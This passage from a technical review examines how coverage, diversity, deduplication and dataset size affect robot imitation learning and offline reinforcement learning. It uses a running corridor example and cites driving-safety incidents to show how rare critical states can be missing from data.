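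A diffusion policy can represent passing the cart on either the left or the right, but it must commit to one side, and only half of the examples show how to pass on that side. If the target policy always goes left, C* is at least 2. By contrast, recordings with the cart in many positions show the robot situations it will face.

Differences in speed can cause the same problem for policies that predict actions in chunks. If two operators follow the same path at different speeds, the faster one gets further within a chunk, so the same image is paired with two conflicting action chunks. Shi and colleagues trained a small model to predict the typical speed for each image, then stretched or compressed the recorded actions to match it. This raised the average score from 0.46 to 0.53, about the same gain as from using 2.5 times as much pretraining data. They deliberately kept differences in path,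 which they regard as legitimate alternative strategies.

*OneDemo* (Qian, Hu and colleagues, 2026) also reduced differences in path. Its method divides one successful demonstration into segments, each tied to an object, and moves each segment along with its object. It uses trial and error to learn when each segment should end and what further correction the segment needs. It generated 1,000 successful trajectories for each of nine simulated two-armed tasks.

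They compared these with a published dataset of the same size. Object positions and orientations covered almost the same range in both datasets, with an average ratio of 1.003, but the robot's movements relative to the objects varied less in the new data on all nine tasks. Behaviour cloning with the same type of network succeeded in 76.3% of trials when trained on the published data and 99.6% when trained on the new data.

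Qian and colleagues suggest that broad coverage of situations combined with consistent behaviour explains the improvement. The result fits that explanation but doesn't rule out others, since the two datasets came from different generators and may differ in other ways. Their coverage measure compares only the width of each range, so it would miss a gap in the middle. The method also isn't offline, because training the generator took about 200,000 simulated attempts per task.

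Even consistent demonstrations have to differ when situations require different behaviour. In two tasks on another benchmark, the robot had to use its left arm for some object positions and its right arm for others. One demonstration was not enough for these tasks, so Qian and colleagues used one for each arm.

### How much should paths vary?

Luo, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Geometric Entropy*, investigated how much variety of path is useful. Their measure covers only the parts of a recording in which the arm moves freely towards a target. It resamples each path to 50 evenly spaced points, places the end of the path at the origin, rotates the path to match the target's orientation and divides by the distance from start to end. Two approaches of the same shape therefore count as identical wherever the object was, which removes most of the variety of situations from the measure.

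Let λ₁, λ₂, … be the variances of the resulting shapes along their principal directions, and let pⱼ be each one's share of the total. The geometric entropy is

H_G = −Σ pⱼ ln pⱼ + ln Σ λⱼ.

The first term grows with the number of independent ways in which the paths differ, and the second grows with the size of those differences. In a simulated cube-stacking task, a scripted arm approached the cube through a point on a circle above it. H_G was 3.67 when the arm used all directions on the largest circle, 3.00 when it used one fixed direction on that circle, and 2.90 when it made no detour.

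Luo and colleagues found that success at stacking first rose with H_G and then fell, and that the best H_G was lower when the learner had more demonstrations. On a real arm with 100 demonstrations per level of variety, stacking success peaked at an H_G of about 3.3, while performance at placing a toy in a basket and opening a drawer only got worse as the paths became more varied. In simulation, a large pretrained model also got steadily worse at stacking as variety increased.

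They attribute these differences to what they call task mastery, and argue that the better a learner already is at a task, the less variety it can use. If a team judges mastery only after seeing the results, this explanation could fit almost any curve. They do propose a test that a team could run beforehand, by measuring success after training on demonstrations with little variety.

A detour probably gives the policy examples of how to continue from positions that a direct path would miss. It probably also gives the policy conflicting examples of what to do where the paths separate. Adding noise to the expert's commands, as Laskey and colleagues did, avoids much of this conflict, because the arm reaches new positions while the expert keeps trying to do the same thing.

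### Removing duplicates

If repeated demonstrations add little, a team might be able to delete some of them. Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *SCIZOR*, developed a method that does this for short chunks of a recording:

1. Divide every trajectory into chunks of equal duration.
2. Turn eight images from each chunk into a list of numbers with a pretrained video encoder, and append the recorded actions.
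3. Group similar chunks into clusters.
4. Within each cluster, mark every chunk whose similarity to another exceeds 0.99, and leave the marked chunks out of training.

Including the actions matters because the robot can do different things in two chunks that look alike. Read literally, the last step would remove both matching chunks, so anyone using this method should make sure to keep one.

SCIZOR also removes poor actions. A second model estimates how much progress the robot made between two images taken 2 seconds apart. If the estimate is well below the elapsed time, SCIZOR drops the corresponding steps.

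The next table gives success rates in percent. The first row is calculated from the gains that Zhang and colleagues report. Within each column, the other three versions had the same share of the data removed.

| Training data | RoboMimic (simulated) | Sirius-Fleet (real robots) | Open X-Embodiment (simulated tests) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 56.9 | 46.7 | 20.0 |
| Without duplicates | 48.3 | 63.3 | 22.1 |
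| Without poor actions | 60.9 | 64.2 | 25.3 |
| Without either | 62.3 | 79.6 | 28.1 |
| Share removed | 29.6% | 7.9% | 15.8% |

The full method helped on all three datasets, by 5.4, 32.9 and 8.1 percentage points. Removing duplicates alone had mixed effects. On RoboMimic, removing nearly 30% of the data as duplicates reduced success by more than 8 points, and in a separate test removing nothing worked best. At the threshold of 0.99, the method classifies only 0.3% of RoboMimic and 4.5% of Open X-Embodiment as duplicates, so the full method mostly removes poor actions.

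Deleting similar examples calls for caution, partly because they can still help average out the noise in an operator's movements. Deletion also changes the balance of the data without adding any. Suppose the corridor log had 995 clear runs and 5 blocked ones, and the team deleted 900 of the clear runs. The blocked runs would then make up 5% of the data instead of 0.5%, and training would give them ten times as much weight, but the team would still have only five of them.

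Reweighting can have a similar effect without discarding data. Most of the sidewalk recordings show a robot driving straight ahead, and the first policies Suomela and colleagues trained with ordinary squared error mostly drove straight too. Giving sharp turns up to ten times the weight made the policies follow their goals better.

The filter for poor actions could be dangerous in the corridor, because a robot that waits for a person makes no progress and pauses were among the most common things the filter removed. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the method assumes steady progress and may mishandle tasks that involve waiting, such as cooking.

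### Keeping the parts that matter

*TSD* (Zhao, Ma and colleagues, 2026) shortens datasets by selecting phases of a task instead of searching for duplicates. It aligns all the demonstrations in time and finds two kinds of phase. Precise phases, such as grasping, are those where the robot's hand positions are most alike across demonstrations, especially when the hand moves slowly. Agile phases are fast turns, such as those around an obstacle. The method keeps 40 demonstrations whole and only these phases from the rest.

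On five simulated tasks, this removed 25.4% of the transitions from sets of 100 demonstrations and 32.0% from sets of 200. Average success changed by between −1.5 and +3.1 percentage points, depending on the type of policy and the size of the set. Keeping randomly chosen segments of the same length gave success rates 16 to 19 points lower than TSD. Using fewer complete demonstrations, with about the same number of transitions, lowered success by 4 to 7 points.

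These results suggest that data that looks alike is not necessarily redundant. TSD keeps grasps, among other phases, even though they look alike in every demonstration and a search for duplicates might remove them first. The policy needs many examples of grasps because small errors in them ruin the task. Movements between grasps vary more, but 40 complete demonstrations seem to be enough for them.

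Zhao and colleagues also used the method to decide what to record next. On three real tasks, operators demonstrated only the selected phases, which took 15% less time than recording complete runs. Average success was 83%, compared with 74% for complete runs with a similar number of transitions. With 90 trials for each approach, that difference could be due to chance.

TSD would probably miss a stop in front of a person. Stopping involves no fast turn, and a stop in 5 of 1,000 runs hardly affects how similar the hand positions are across the dataset. The stop would stay in the data mainly if one of those five runs were among the 40 complete demonstrations, a probability of about 18%.

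Agia, Sinha and colleagues (2025), in *CUPID*, measure a demonstration's influence as the rate at which the trained policy's expected return would change if that demonstration had slightly more weight in training. To estimate this, they run the policy 25 to 100 times and calculate how strongly each step of the demonstration pushed the policy towards the actions it took in those runs. A push counts in the demonstration's favour if the run succeeded and against it if the run failed.

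Selecting demonstrations by influence often gave different choices from more intuitive measures of quality, which sometimes did worse than choosing at random. In one experiment, a robot had to tuck a bin under a shelf. Two thirds of the demonstrations slid the bin into place, and the rest picked it up first. For the test, the researchers shifted the weight inside the bin so that sliding no longer worked reliably. The policy trained on the original data always slid the bin and failed every time. A quality measure that favours predictable demonstrations ranked the more varied pick-up runs lower, and the policy trained on its selection still slid the bin. Selecting by influence raised the success rate to between 84% and 88%.

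The case for consistent responses therefore holds only if the chosen response works in deployment. The bin looked the same in the test as in training, so the demonstrations did not show that picking it up would become the better choice. The researchers needed trial runs under the new conditions to learn this.

How much data a team can safely delete also depends on the task. Agia and colleagues found that about 15% of the demonstrations were enough for the best performance at lifting a cube, but removing almost any demonstration made a policy worse at fitting a square nut onto a peg. In the corridor, this method would depend on the trial runs including the critical state. There is about a 12% chance that the robot would meet a person in at least one of 25 daytime runs, and without such a run, the method cannot identify the five demonstrations of stopping as valuable.

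## Experiments in offline reinforcement learning: coverage against return

The robot experiments above mostly trained policies by imitation. Offline reinforcement learning can also learn from poor actions, so a team with a fixed recording budget has to choose between recording better behaviour and recording more varied behaviour.

### Distinct pairs and average return

*A Dataset Perspective on Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Schweighofer, Dinu and colleagues, 2021) introduced two measures that later experiments adopted. The coverage measure is the number of distinct state-action pairs in a dataset, divided by the number in a reference dataset of the same size from the same task. The return measure is the average return of the dataset's trajectories, rescaled so that a random policy scores 0 and an expert scores 1.

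The coverage measure is a simpler substitute for the entropy of the data distribution, −Σ μ(s, a) ln μ(s, a), which is largest when all state-action pairs are equally common. The exponential of this entropy is an effective number of distinct pairs. If a log contains k pairs equally often, the effective number is k. Otherwise it is smaller than the number of distinct pairs. For example, if 1,000 transitions contain one pair 901 times and 99 others once each, there are 100 distinct pairs but the effective number is 2.2.

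Neither number is a good measure of how well a log covers critical states. Suppose each corridor run counts as either "clear" or "blocked". A log with 5 blocked runs in 1,000 has an effective number of 1.03, compared with 1 for a log with none, so the five most important runs hardly affect it. The plain count rises from 1 to 2, but a single blocked run would raise it just as much. Adding an irrelevant detail to the state, such as the colour of the walls, can also increase both numbers without changing the return.

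### Which algorithms need coverage

Schweighofer and colleagues tested the two measures on six simulated tasks with deterministic transitions, including simple control problems and small arcade-style games. For each task, they collected data in five ways:

- from a random policy
- from an expert
- from a mixture of 80% random and 20% expert data
- from an expert that chose a random action 20% of the time
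- from the whole training history of an online learner.

They repeated this five times, which gave 150 datasets. All datasets for a task had the same number of transitions, either 100,000 or 2 million, so dataset size can't explain the differences between them. They then trained nine algorithms five times on each dataset, for a total of 6,750 policies.

The results depended on the type of algorithm. Deep Q-networks and two variants needed high coverage. These algorithms choose the action with the highest estimated value, without penalising actions that are rare in the data. Three algorithms that keep the learned policy close to the recorded behaviour did well if either coverage or return was high, or if both were moderate. Behaviour cloning worked well only with high-return data, where it was competitive with the best algorithms.

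Schweighofer and colleagues scored each training run by the best policy it produced, which they identified by testing policies in the environment. A team working offline can't run those tests, so its results would probably be worse, especially with algorithms whose performance fluctuates during training. The coverage measure counts every state-action pair equally, so the experiment doesn't show whether some pairs matter more than others.

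### Learning to schedule from random schedules

Random data is usually the weakest source for offline reinforcement learning. *Generalizing Beyond Suboptimality* (van Remmerden, Bukhsh and Zhang, 2025) reports an exception in job-shop scheduling, in which a factory must assign the steps of many jobs to machines and finish the last job as early as possible. Its algorithm is a form of Q-learning that lowers value estimates for actions outside the data.

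The datasets contain solutions to 500 training problems of each size, produced by simple dispatching rules, by a genetic algorithm (which improves a population of schedules by recombining and altering them) or by random choices. Other datasets used the rules but replaced their choice with a random one 10% or 20% of the time. The last column of the table shows how much longer the learned policy's schedules took than the best known ones. The counts of distinct pairs are relative to the dataset from the rules.

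| Source of the data | Trajectories per problem | Distinct pairs | Return measure | Excess time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules | 16 | 1.00 | 0.58 | 12.3% |
| Genetic algorithm | 200 | 2.96 | 0.89 | 13.1% |
| Rules and genetic algorithm | 216 | 3.96 | 0.81 | 11.3% |
| Random | 100 | 7.70 | 0.58 | 10.7% |
| Rules, 10% random | 100 | 6.82 | 0.64 | 11.0% |
| Rules, 20% random | 100 | 7.37 | 0.63 | 10.9% |

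The policy trained on random data was the best in the table, even though that data's return measure was as low as that of the rules. A single schedule from this policy was still worse than the genetic algorithm's best schedules, which took 6.7% longer than the best known ones. The best of 100 schedules from the policy took 5.9% longer than the best known ones.

The datasets differ in size, so some comparisons are hard to interpret. The random dataset has 7.7 times as many distinct pairs as the dataset from the rules, but it also has 6.25 times as many trajectories, which may account for most of the difference. The comparison with the genetic algorithm's dataset is more convincing, because the random dataset has 2.6 times as many distinct pairs with half as many trajectories.

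In the last three rows, which have equal numbers of trajectories, the policy got slightly worse as coverage fell, even though the return measure rose. The difference between purely random data and rules with 10% random choices was only 0.3 percentage points, but it was statistically significant in a comparison across individual problems. The difference between purely random data and rules with 20% random choices was smaller and just missed significance.

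Two further datasets combined the genetic algorithm's 200 trajectories per problem with 50 from the partly random rules. Adding the trajectories with 20% random choices raised the number of distinct pairs from 2.96 to 8.38 and reduced the excess time from 13.1% to 10.5%, the lowest of any dataset. Across all eight datasets, the rank correlation between distinct pairs and excess time was −0.95, while the return measure was not significantly correlated with excess time. The number of trajectories was a much weaker predictor than distinct pairs, with a rank correlation of only about −0.4.

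More training problems of the same kind also helped little. For the smallest problem size, van Remmerden and colleagues found that training on random solutions to 10 problems (1,000 trajectories) worked about as well as training on random solutions to all 500 (50,000 trajectories).

Not all of the other algorithms benefited from random data. Behaviour cloning had an excess of 13.9% with the genetic algorithm's data and 21.9% with random data. Implicit Q-learning, which never estimates the value of actions outside the data, did worst with random data.

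### Why scheduling is unusual

Van Remmerden and colleagues attribute the success of random data to two properties of scheduling. Each decision receives an immediate reward that measures exactly how much it lengthened the schedule. All trajectories for a given problem also have the same length, because even a random scheduler eventually schedules every step of every job. A robot acting at random, by contrast, may fall over in the first second and record nothing about the rest of the task.

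To test this explanation, they removed these properties one at a time for the smallest problem size. The table shows the resulting excess times.

| Source of the data | Unchanged | 10% chance of ending at each step | Same penalty for every delay | Reward only at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules | 11.9% | 27.4% | 19.8% | 13.7% |
| Genetic algorithm | 11.9% | 38.0% | 17.6% | 12.9% |
| Rules and genetic algorithm | 11.9% | 33.8% | 17.7% | 12.9% |
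| Random | 11.6% | 39.1% | 20.5% | 13.7% |

Random data went from best to worst, or tied for worst, in all three tests. This supports the explanation, but random data initially led by only 0.3 points at this size, less than the typical variation between training runs. The early endings are also harder to explain than the other two changes. With a 10% chance of stopping at each step, only about 1 trajectory in 200 would reach its fiftieth step. With early endings, the data from the rules were best, and they had the fewest trajectories, the lowest coverage and a low return.

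### Misleading measures of coverage

In *Scalable Offline Reinforcement Learning for Mean Field Games*, Brunnbauer, Lemmel and colleagues (2024) trained policies for large crowds in which each agent's reward depends on how crowded its surroundings are. Across 100 datasets, performance was strongly related to the share of all possible state-action pairs that the data contained, and only weakly to the data's average return. But the datasets ranged from 1,000 to 100,000 trajectories, and the comparison did not separate coverage from size. Larger datasets usually contain more distinct pairs, so coverage can look like a good predictor simply because more data help.

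Another of their experiments shows more about where coverage is needed. The agents had to spread out evenly over four rooms, and every dataset had 100,000 trajectories. Random behaviour rarely reached the room farthest from the start, and the policy trained on this data failed to spread the agents into that room. Policies trained on data from an expert or a half-trained policy did well.

Coverage can also be measured as the size of the region that the data span. This avoids counting pairs but can be even more misleading. Swazinna, Udluft and Runkler (2021), in *Measuring Data Quality for Dataset Selection in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, took the lowest and highest recorded value of each state variable and calculated the volume of the resulting box as a share of the state space. They found no correlation between this share and either exploration or performance. As with Qian and colleagues'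 comparison of ranges, the box can be large even when the data leave a gap in the middle.

Swazinna and colleagues also point out that a dataset can cover many states but few of the actions possible in them. If an operator always takes the same action in a given state, randomness in the environment can still produce varied trajectories, but the learner can't tell what a different action would have done. They therefore suggest measuring how random the recorded actions are, along with how far the best recorded return exceeds the average.

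Random actions can also produce variety of little use. In *Learning to Play by Imitating Humans* (Dinyari, Sermanet and Lynch, 2020), a person steered a simulated robot arm for 32 minutes to play with objects on a table. A policy trained on this recording succeeded in 65.6% of attempts across 18 tasks, such as opening a drawer. Adding 10 hours of data from a network that imitated the person's play raised the success rate to 74.6%, whereas adding data from random arm movements lowered it. Random movements pass through many arm positions but seldom open a door or pick up a block.

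When a smaller network generated the 10 hours of imitated play, success fell to 54.2%, well below the result from the human recording alone. Dinyari and colleagues attribute the larger network's advantage to its more varied behaviour, but it may also have imitated the person more accurately. These policies learned by imitation, so their training included no direct signal that an action was poor.

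### Coverage where a good policy goes

*The Impact of Data Distribution on Q-learning with Function Approximation* (Santos, Carvalho and colleagues, 2021) provides the most direct evidence that the location of coverage matters. The experiments used data from six simple environments, generated by policies that ranged from optimal to deliberately bad. A second version of the datasets included every state-action pair at least once. Because the transitions were nearly deterministic, one example was enough to show what an action does.

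Adding the missing state-action pairs greatly improved deep Q-networks, which had performed poorly even when trained on optimal trajectories. But performance still declined as the data distribution moved further from that of an optimal policy. Missing information can't explain this decline, because the data contained everything necessary. Santos and colleagues suggest that some distributions prevent value estimates from spreading properly from one state to another during training. The frequency of each pair probably matters too, because a pair that appears once in 50,000 transitions contributes very little to the average error that the network is trained to minimise.

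They take the result as a sign that a finite concentrability coefficient may not be enough. But a finite coefficient can still be very large. If a good policy spends 2% of its steps on a pair that appears once in 50,000 transitions, C* is at least 1,000, so the guarantees for offline reinforcement learning are also weak.

Complete coverage wasn't necessary either. In a task where an underpowered car must climb a hill, data covering 68% of all pairs gave a score of 0.97, compared with 0.94 for data spread evenly over every pair. Spreading data evenly is mainly useful when nobody knows which pairs a good policy visits, because it limits the coefficient for every policy at once.

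The learned policy may also need data near the states a good policy visits, because it will make mistakes. In *Is Value Learning Really the Main Bottleneck in Offline RL?*, Park, Frans and colleagues (2024) compared learned policies with near-optimal ones on three sets of states: the training data, held-out data from the same source, and the states the learned policy reached itself. They trained policies offline on six tasks and then continued training them in the environment. In many of the tasks, the policies' accuracy then improved on the states they reached themselves but stayed the same on both sets of recorded states. Accuracy on the states they reached was also the best predictor of performance.

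Park and colleagues then compared data from experts with different amounts of noise added to their actions. On two tasks, a four-legged robot in a maze and a robot hand turning a pen, policies trained on noisier data generally performed better, even though the recorded actions were worse. They recommend prioritizing coverage over optimality, particularly around the states that an optimal policy is likely to visit. A noisy expert still stays fairly close to a good path, so the experiment is better evidence for covering those states than for variety in general.

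The benefit also depended on how the algorithm used the data. In the maze, a method that imitates recorded actions, weighting each by the exponential of its estimated advantage, made poor use of small, varied datasets. One transition with a weight of e¹⁰ counts as much as about 3,000 with a weight of e², so the effective sample size can be tiny even when coverage is good.

The corridor has 100 states and two actions, which gives 200 possible state-action pairs. Suppose an operator records 1,000 runs at night, when nobody is around, and pauses at a random position in each. The log will contain about half of all pairs. The expert's daytime log, with five blocked runs, contains only about a quarter, because the expert never pauses without a reason. The night log therefore scores much higher on a count of distinct pairs, although it has no example of stopping for a person.

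Weighting each pair by how often a good policy encounters it ranks the logs correctly, but only by a small margin. The night log covers 99.5% of the good policy's steps and the daytime log covers all of them, assuming people always stand in the same place. To make the missing 0.5% count for more, the team would also have to weight each state by how serious a mistake there would be.

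## Judging whether a set of demonstrations is sufficient

A theorem about behaviour cloning can help a team decide whether to stop recording demonstrations, but only if the data meet its premises and it bounds the quantity the team cares about. If either condition fails, a correct theorem could lead the corridor team to conclude wrongly that its 1,000 demonstrations are enough.

### Four errors

The team may count the wrong unit, for example by treating the 1,000 runs as independent when only the 20 sessions are. It should count the units that the recording process samples independently.

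This error is easy to make with driving datasets. *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning* (2025), a study from the self-driving company Waymo, used 541 million training examples drawn from 447,000 hours of driving. The examples are overlapping windows cut from 30-second segments. The recordings would fill about 54 million segments, so each segment supplies about ten examples, and many segments probably come from the same drive.

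The recordings may also leave out conditions that occur in deployment, as the night log does. The team has to compare the conditions in which it recorded with those in which it will use the robot. It can then record in the missing conditions or keep the robot out of them.

In 2026, Waymo's cars had a defect that made them liable to slow down but not stop for flooded lanes on faster roads (*Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026*, from the US road safety regulator NHTSA, 2026). While Waymo worked on a permanent fix, it tightened the weather limits on where and when the cars could drive (NHTSA, 2026). Such limits help whether the fault lies in the training data or elsewhere.

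A policy can meet a guarantee on average return and still fail in the critical state. A robot that never stops for people loses at most 0.5% of the maximum return, so it can fail in every blocked run and still meet a guarantee that the loss is at most 1%. The team can set a separate target for blocked runs and measure performance on them directly, instead of tightening the limit on average loss.

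Waymo's cars in Austin, Texas, repeatedly passed school buses that had stopped for children. Koopman's *The Waymo School Bus Problem* reports that the company responded to one violation by pointing out that its cars had 12 times fewer crashes injuring pedestrians than human drivers. That average may be correct but reveal little about how the cars behave around school buses. Waymo believed that a November 2025 software update had made its cars better than people in this situation, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). But violations continued, and School Transportation News' *Waymo driverless vehicles continue to illegally pass school buses* reports that the school district had counted 24 by mid-January. The driving policy was not always the only problem, since in one January case a remote human assistant wrongly told the car that the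 bus had no active signals, according to the NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents.

Finally, the test set may share sessions with the training set. If the team sets aside 200 of its 1,000 runs at random, each session supplies about ten test runs and leaves about 40 for training. Suppose the policy has learned to cross under the lighting of each recorded day, and succeeds in all the recorded sessions but only 60% of new ones. Its success rate on the random test set will be 100%. Training on 19 sessions and testing on the other, repeated for each session, would give about 60% on average, with a standard error of about 11 percentage points because there are only 20 sessions.

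Even with a properly separated test set, only comparing predictions with recorded actions can be a misleading measure of how well a policy performs. Bansal and colleagues tested their driving policies on 10,000 held-out examples. The plain behavioral cloning policy predicted the expert's path more accurately than their final policy, but the final policy drove far better in simulation.

### 598 draws or a few staged runs

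For a state with probability 0.005, the chance that n independent draws include it at least once reaches 95% at

n = ln 0.05 / ln 0.995 ≈ 598.

The corridor team has only 20 sessions, and 598 sessions of 50 runs each would take 29,900 runs. If the team instead recorded one run at each of 598 randomly chosen times, it would need fewer runs than it already has. To have a 95% chance of getting at least five blocked runs, it would need about 1,830 runs recorded this way.

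Asking a colleague to stand in the corridor is much easier. But ten runs with the same colleague in the same spot provide little more information than one, so the team should vary the person, their clothes, where they stand and when they appear. It should also label these runs so that it can exclude them when estimating how often people block the way. A colleague who expects the robot may still behave differently from a stranger who doesn't, and the team can only stage situations it has thought of.

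### Inferring what the expert wants

Trinh, Chen and Brown (2022), in *Autonomous Assessment of Demonstration Sufficiency via Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, propose a test that doesn't depend on a fixed count. The robot works out which reward functions could explain the demonstrations, and checks whether its policy would do well under nearly all of them:

1. Assume that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, and that the expert chooses action a in state s with probability proportional to exp(βQ(s, a)). Q is the expected return after that action if all later actions are optimal, and a larger β means a more reliable expert.
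2. Draw many sets of weights from the posterior distribution, which favours weights that explain the demonstrations well.
3. For each set, calculate the normalised regret, (V* − V_robot)/(V* − V_random), where the three values are the expected returns of the optimal policy, the robot's policy and a random one. Zero is optimal, and 1 is no better than random.
4. Stop collecting demonstrations if the 95th percentile of these regrets is below a chosen threshold.

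Because the number of samples is limited, the robot uses a cautious estimate of the percentile. For example, with 100 independent samples, there is a 96% chance that the second-largest regret exceeds the true 95th percentile.

Trinh and colleagues tested the method on four simulated tasks, including a simple driving task and a moon landing. In the two tasks with discrete states, it was almost always right about whether the demonstrations were sufficient. It needed at least 25% fewer demonstrations than a rule that stopped when the policy matched held-out demonstrations. A rule that stopped once the policy no longer changed was much less accurate. Trinh and colleagues point out that a policy may stop changing just because successive demonstrations contain similar information. Successive demonstrations also contain similar information when a team keeps recording in one session.

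In a study with 11 people, the robot asked for actions in 22% to 25% of states before it stopped, compared with 45% to 69% under the other two rules. Older bounds on the number of demonstrations would have required about 1.6 million for a normalised regret of 0.1 on a set of small grid tasks.

Coverage in these experiments was favourable because the simulated demonstrations came from states chosen uniformly at random, so rare situations were as likely to appear as common ones. The robot must also share the demonstrator's features and be able to find a good policy for any reward function, which normally requires a model of the environment or suitable data about it.

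The method can notice a critical state that the demonstrations lack, because they leave its weight uncertain. But it may not treat the gap as serious. Suppose that crossing the corridor earns w₁ and hitting a person earns w₂, with w₁² + w₂² = 1. All the demonstrations show a clear corridor, so they establish only that w₁ is positive, and every direction of (w₁, w₂) that fits this remains equally likely. The learned policy always drives on, while a random policy never gets across and hits anyone in the way. If w₂ is negative, the normalised regret is

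p|w₂| / ((1 − p)w₁ + p|w₂|).

If 0.5% of runs start with a person in the way (p = 0.005), the 95th percentile is about 3%, so a robot with a 10% threshold would judge its demonstrations sufficient. If half of all runs started that way, the percentile would be 86%, and the robot would request more demonstrations.

Trinh and colleagues also describe a version in which the robot requests a demonstration from the state with the highest 95th-percentile regret, regardless of how common that state is. In this example, the robot would request one from the blocked corridor first, though the team would still have to include people in the features and the list of states. In the two discrete tasks, this version reduced the share of states that needed a demonstration by about 13%.

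### Testing the finished policy

A team can also run the finished policy and count failures. This is no longer strictly offline, but it involves only the policy the team wants to use, whereas a learning guarantee has to hold for every policy the learner might have chosen. The upper bounds in the table use the same formula as the bound for a state that never appears in the data, at 95% confidence. The last column assumes that the robot handles clear corridors perfectly.

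| Test without a failure | Upper bound on failures | Chance that a robot that never stops passes |
|---|---|---|
| 59 random runs | 5% of all runs | 74% |
| 299 random runs | 1% of all runs | 22% |
| 598 random runs | 0.5% of all runs | 5% |
| 29 staged runs with a person | 10% of blocked runs | 0% |

Random tests find a rare state no faster than random demonstrations do, but staged tests are far more efficient. The shared-policy bound for behaviour cloning required about 145,000 independent demonstrations to guarantee failure in at most a tenth of blocked runs, while 29 staged tests can establish the same limit for one policy. The tests must be independent draws from the kinds of obstruction that matter, and should use a dummy for safety. If the robot fails and the team retrains it, the new policy needs a new set of tests.

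Monitoring during deployment can give some protection against untested states. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (Agia, 2026) describes monitors that check for inconsistent behaviour and unexpected changes in task progress, without needing examples of failure. However, a robot that drives steadily towards a person may not show either sign in time to be stopped.

### A gate based on coverage

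Steier proposes that teams check the coverage of an offline dataset before deploying a policy trained on it. The check simulates the policy in a learned model of the environment. At each step, a classifier then learns to distinguish the simulated state-action pairs from the recorded ones, and its output gives each recorded pair a weight. The dataset passes if three conditions hold at every step:

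- The effective sample size, calculated from the weights with Kish's formula, is at least 200.
- The 99th percentile of the weights is at most 30.
- The 95th percentile of the leverage scores is at most 0.5. A leverage score is the reciprocal of the number of samples in a direction, so this limits the share of data in directions with fewer than two samples.

Steier calls these thresholds practical defaults and recommends stricter ones where the stakes are higher. In his worked example, 5,000 random runs in a 10 × 10 grid fail all three conditions, with an effective sample size of 74. Adding 200 runs near the gaps in coverage raises the effective sample size to 312, and the dataset passes.

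The example illustrates the value of targeted collection but isn't good evidence for it, because its numbers are inconsistent. The 95th percentile of the leverage scores is 0.81 before the extra runs. With a separate feature for each state-action pair, only a pair that appears once can score that high. If the grid has four actions, there are 400 possible pairs, and on average at most about 147 of them would appear exactly once. That is about 3% of the 5,000 pairs recorded at each step, but the reported percentile requires 5%.

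The check also can't detect a missing critical state. A model learned from clear corridors will rarely simulate a blocked one, so the simulated and recorded pairs will look alike. Even if the team adds blocked corridors to the simulation by hand, the check calculates weights and leverage scores only for recorded pairs, so the effective sample size would still be 1,000.

The team could improve on this by calculating the leverage score of a blocked corridor directly from a photograph taken for the purpose. This works if the features distinguish the photograph from one of an empty corridor. The team should also count sessions when calculating the effective sample size, which would then be at most 20 for the corridor log. Even 200 independent runs would have a 37% chance of containing no blocked corridor.

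### Evidence from driving

The 2018 work by Bansal and colleagues is an early example of a large dataset with poor state coverage. Its roughly 30 million examples contained no real collisions, and the team removed highway driving because the policy's view extended only 64 metres ahead.

A policy trained by plain cloning on these examples did well in simulations of ordinary situations, such as stopping at red lights and following a lane. But when it started off-centre on the approach to a bend, it recovered in none of 20 scenarios. With a parked car in the way, it hit the car about half the time. The final policy, which had also trained with artificial recoveries and penalties, hit the car 10% of the time.

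More recent work suggests that the choice of examples still matters. *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving* (2026) cites a 2024 study by Zheng and colleagues in which adding rare scenarios helped more than adding randomly chosen ones. *Collision-Aware Vision-Language Learning for End-to-End Driving with Multimodal Infraction Datasets* (2026) trained a collision detector on 5,000 collision clips and a varying number of normal clips. Increasing the normal clips from 5,000 to 10,000 helped considerably, but adding more brought no consistent gain. The experiment isolates the effect of adding only ordinary data, although it tested a detector rather than a driving policy.

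Because rare events are hard to record, some researchers generate them. In *OpenLongTail* (2026), training on synthetic recordings of rare events raised a policy's average score in 53 simulated events from 0.534 to 0.748. Training on real recordings from several cameras gave 0.764. The policy trained on synthetic recordings had no collisions, but if the 53 events were independent draws, its collision rate in such events could still be as high as 5.5%. *FPD-Drive* (2026) used generated scenes to fill a gap in ordinary driving, and 157,000 of its 158,800 generated scenes were of left and right turns.

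Generated data can also have coverage gaps. *Latent World Models for Automated Driving* (2026) warns that methods for generating dangerous scenes may produce only a narrow range of them, and that researchers have no standard way to measure coverage of rare events.

Even failures in deployment can be highly correlated. The Washington Times (2026) lists 13 cases in which Waymo's cars drove into freeway construction zones. One happened in Phoenix on April 11, five there on April 19 and seven in the San Francisco Bay Area on May 18. These probably provide much less information than 13 failures at unrelated sites would. Waymo recalled nearly 3,900 cars in June, but three cars entered another closure on November 5. California then barred the company's driverless cars from its freeways, according to Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026).

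The data in Waymo's scaling study included construction zones, road closures and freeways. If the deployed cars were trained on similar data, examples of each category were not enough to prevent the failures behind the recall. But a lack of examples may not have been the cause, because according to the recall report, the cars may have given too much priority to avoiding other hazards, as well as failing to recognise the construction zones.

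### The case for counting

The number of demonstrations is a much better guide to coverage when the data come from large-scale, real-world use. An event that happens once in 1,000 hours of driving would appear about 1.4 times in the 60 days of driving that Bansal and colleagues used, but about 450 times in the 447,000 hours of Waymo's scaling study. If those hours include enough different places and days, the data cover that event well.

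Collecting many independent runs also helps cover states that nobody has thought of. With 598 independent runs, any particular state that has at least a 0.5% probability of appearing in a run has at least a 95% chance of appearing at least once. About 1,060 runs are enough to give the same chance of seeing all of ten such states, and about 1,520 are enough for 100. By contrast, staging 100 situations takes about ten times as much work as staging ten, and somebody has to list them first.

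Counts are also easy for an outsider to check, since recording times and locations show the number of runs and sessions without any need to choose features or train a model. C* is harder to check because it usually depends on an optimal policy that the team doesn't know. Any estimate has to use a substitute, such as the learned policy, which may never visit the states that matter. If the best route goes through a room missing from the log, the log can still appear to have excellent coverage when measured against a learned policy that stays out of that room.
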